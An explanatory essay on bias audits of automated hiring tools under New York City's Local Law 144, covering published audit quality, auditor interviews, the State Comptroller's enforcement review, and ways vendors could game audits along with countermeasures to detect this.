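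An employer with a bad result has a financial reason not to publish it. The maximum penalty is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 for a single violation that lasts a year. A published ratio of 0.6 could help applicants bring a discrimination case that costs the employer much more. Federal enforcement of disparate impact has since declined, but private lawsuits have not.

*Mobley v. Workday* is the best-known of these lawsuits. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023, saying that employers using its screening tools had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let him argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, which could make a vendor liable along with its customers. In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for the age discrimination claim to proceed as a nationwide collective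 action, which other applicants aged 40 and over can join. Workday denies discriminating, and neither ruling decided whether it had.

An audit under Local Law 144 would not settle the claim about age, because the law covers only sex, race and ethnicity. A lawsuit can go further because claimants can ask the court to order a company to hand over records, which an auditor working without the company's consent can't do.

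### What the published audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for audits posted between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the earlier result disappeared.

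In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the 9 out of 386 in the earlier study because the law calls for up to 23 ratios in each audit, so a small share of low ratios can affect many audits. All the low ratios involved race or a combination of race and sex, and none came from comparing men with women overall.

The ratios are less certain than they look, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has n known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and x applicants have no group on record, the group's true selection rate must satisfy

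s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

The lower limit is the group's selection rate if all the unknown applicants belong to the group and the tool rejected them all. The upper limit is the rate if the tool selected them all. In the city's own example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, and 250 people had no sex or race on record. The Black selection rate could be anywhere from 27% to 66%. With the White rate held at 52%, the ratio, published as 0.84, could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27.

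By this calculation, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to a single group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

Some of the data had little connection with hiring. About 16% of the reports used test data, and in at least one case the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores produce similar rates for every group, however the real tool behaves. Several companies, including JetBlue and Pfizer, posted audits of HireVue's tools that contained many identical results, perhaps because the companies' data had been pooled. Readers could not tell how much of the data came from each company.

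Many of the audits also contained plain errors. In 54% of them, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition because no group can have a higher selection rate than the most selected one. In some tables, the selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number of applicants. One vendor announced that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", though the public version apparently did not say how many applicants were in each group.

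### What the auditors said

Groves and colleagues interviewed sixteen people in 2023, who described how such audits come about. The law binds the employer, but the vendor often holds the data and may not want to release it. Confidentiality agreements between employer and vendor caused further problems. One auditor called the client's vendor "our only adversarial" party and reported having to be aggressive to get the data.

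Auditors who did get data had a lot of freedom in how they used it. The same auditor said that, if acting in bad faith, "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but added that they would never do this. Some auditors inferred race from names despite the ban. One auditor described a client that had no data on sex and assumed that half of its applicants were women, as in the national population.

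The interviewees disagreed about an auditor's role. Some helped clients fix the problems they found, and others thought this destroyed their independence. American law forbids financial auditors to sell certain other services to the companies they audit, but Local Law 144 has no such ban. Some employers had another of their own departments do the audit, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that bars an employer's own employees from doing it.

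Most of the auditors liked the law's aims, and one called it a "first pancake", meaning a poor first attempt that makes later ones better. Another said it had led clients to document their AI systems for the first time. These are benefits to the companies, but Groves and colleagues found no sign that the results for job applicants were an important influence on the audits.

### The Comptroller's audit and the city's response

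In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how DCWP enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had checked 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

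Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* summarizes the problems as concerning the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. The paper comes from DCI Consulting, a firm that sells these audits. Nobody has proved the 17 possible violations, and one company may account for several of them. But all 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits, so the check could not catch an employer that used a tool and published nothing.

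DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find such employers, and it received very few. The small number of complaints is weak evidence that employers were complying. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer.

Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but according to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller concluded that DCWP could act without a complaint and rarely did. DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better reviews of the published audits. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the possible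 violations the Comptroller had found.

The city may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), published in November, describes a more aggressive DCWP with more money, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly of the Federal Trade Commission. The description covers the department's work in general and may not extend to hiring tools. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* still gives July 2023 as the effective date of the audit rule, so employers have no sign yet of tougher requirements. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated tools affect employees.

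Other states have not copied the audit requirement. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that Connecticut's new law, which applies from October 2027, is partly modeled on New York's but requires notices instead of audits. Connecticut courts may consider evidence of bias testing in discrimination cases, which gives employers some reason to test. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, but it does not require them to measure that effect.

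### How to produce a favourable result

New York's experience shows that an audit can follow the rules and still mislead. An employer or provider that wants a good result can look for a sample, measure or model version that produces one, sometimes without fully admitting this to itself.

Suppose a model selects 50% of group A and 38% of group B, a ratio of 0.76, and 100 people from each group apply every quarter. By chance, the ratio will be 0.8 or higher in about two quarters out of five. Over two years, at least one of the eight quarters is almost certain to reach 0.8 and look acceptable. New York's rules let an employer limit an audit to a particular period if the summary explains why, so an employer could choose a favorable quarter and usually find a plausible explanation for the choice.

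To prevent this, the auditor should draw the sample from the complete log of applications. The auditor also needs a way to check that the log is complete, for example by comparing the number of entries with the number of confirmation emails the employer sent. Numbering each application when it arrives makes later deletions easier to spot.

Choosing the measure afterwards is even easier, unless the employer has to give the auditor its bias profile before anyone runs a test.

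A provider can also submit one version of a model to the auditor and sell another, or program the system to recognise the auditor's test applications and treat them differently. An auditor who can only submit applications and see the results might never find out, but one with the log and the model could rerun a random sample of real applications and compare the new scores with the original ones. If the provider had used a different model for 5% of applicants, and it gave them different scores, a sample of 100 would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. The comparison works only if the audited model gives an application the same score every time.

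A provider that refuses to let anyone see its model can still use cryptography to show which model produced a score. The provider first publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the model's file that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the file. It then attaches a zero-knowledge proof to each score, which is mathematical evidence that the model with the published hash produced that score from that application. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the model. A rejected applicant could use it to confirm that the model that scored her was the one the auditor tested.

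These proofs take far more computing power than calculating the scores, which makes them expensive for large models. They also don't establish whether the sample was fair or the labels were right. A provider could prove that its model has a ratio of 0.95 on applicants it had selected to produce that ratio.

### Tools for the rest of the audit

Fairness toolkits do little to help an auditor get data or check that it is complete. Ojewale and colleagues classified 390 tools for AI audits, from software to written guides, and held 27 interviews with 35 practitioners. They divided the audit process into seven stages. They found many tools for setting standards and evaluating systems, but far fewer for discovering harms, communicating results or pressing for changes afterwards.

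Practitioners often adapted tools or built their own. They struggled to obtain data that nobody had tampered with and to protect the integrity of the audit. An earlier survey of 152 practitioners, which Ojewale and colleagues cite, found that 62% used existing tools such as AI Fairness 360, but only 7% had a standard framework for the whole audit.

The collection of tools ends in September 2023 and is mostly in English, so it may miss newer work. But the gap in discovering harms has apparently not closed. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (November 2026) still lists harm discovery among the neglected parts of auditing. For our employer, harm discovery would mean finding out about the women who never saw the job advertisement, or the people who gave up because the form didn't work with a screen reader. An auditor is more likely to learn about them from a complaints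 line or interviews than from a dataset.

Even a good audit may be of little use to later auditors if they cannot read the report. Holstege and colleagues point out that organisations do not always have to disclose their audit reports, which slows the development of shared standards.

### Standard automated tests

A standard automated test could solve some of these problems. A regulator could give every employer the same script, which would read a log in a fixed format and calculate the counts, ratios and number of unknowns. Running it would cost very little, so employers could do it every quarter, and the results would be comparable between employers and from year to year. A shared script would also have prevented an error found in more than half of the audits in New York, which contained ratios that did not follow the city's definition.

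The auditing firm Eticas has built such software for Local Law 144. However, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) found that automating the calculation exposed problems with the rules, including the groups they cover, the metrics and the reliability of the data. A script would process random scores the same way as real ones. It would also give our employer the same misleadingly high 0.98 if the law still allowed pooling.

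A test known in advance also encourages vendors to build models that pass it. pymetrics did this openly, and most of its positions had acceptable ratios, so the effect isn't all bad. But a vendor that builds a model to pass tests for sex and race bias has no particular reason to check for age or disability bias, and customers who see that the model passed may not ask about either.

The case for standard tests is still strong if people use them to find problems and not to certify that there are none. A low ratio in a large sample of real applicants is a good reason to investigate, but a high ratio rules out only a large gap in selection rates for those groups and that period. Employers should therefore publish the counts and ratios without the word "passed".

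A regulator could use the results to decide which employers to audit. If it can afford 50 full audits a year among 1,000 employers, it might audit the 40 with the worst results and choose the other ten at random. An employer that reported perfect ratios could still be audited.
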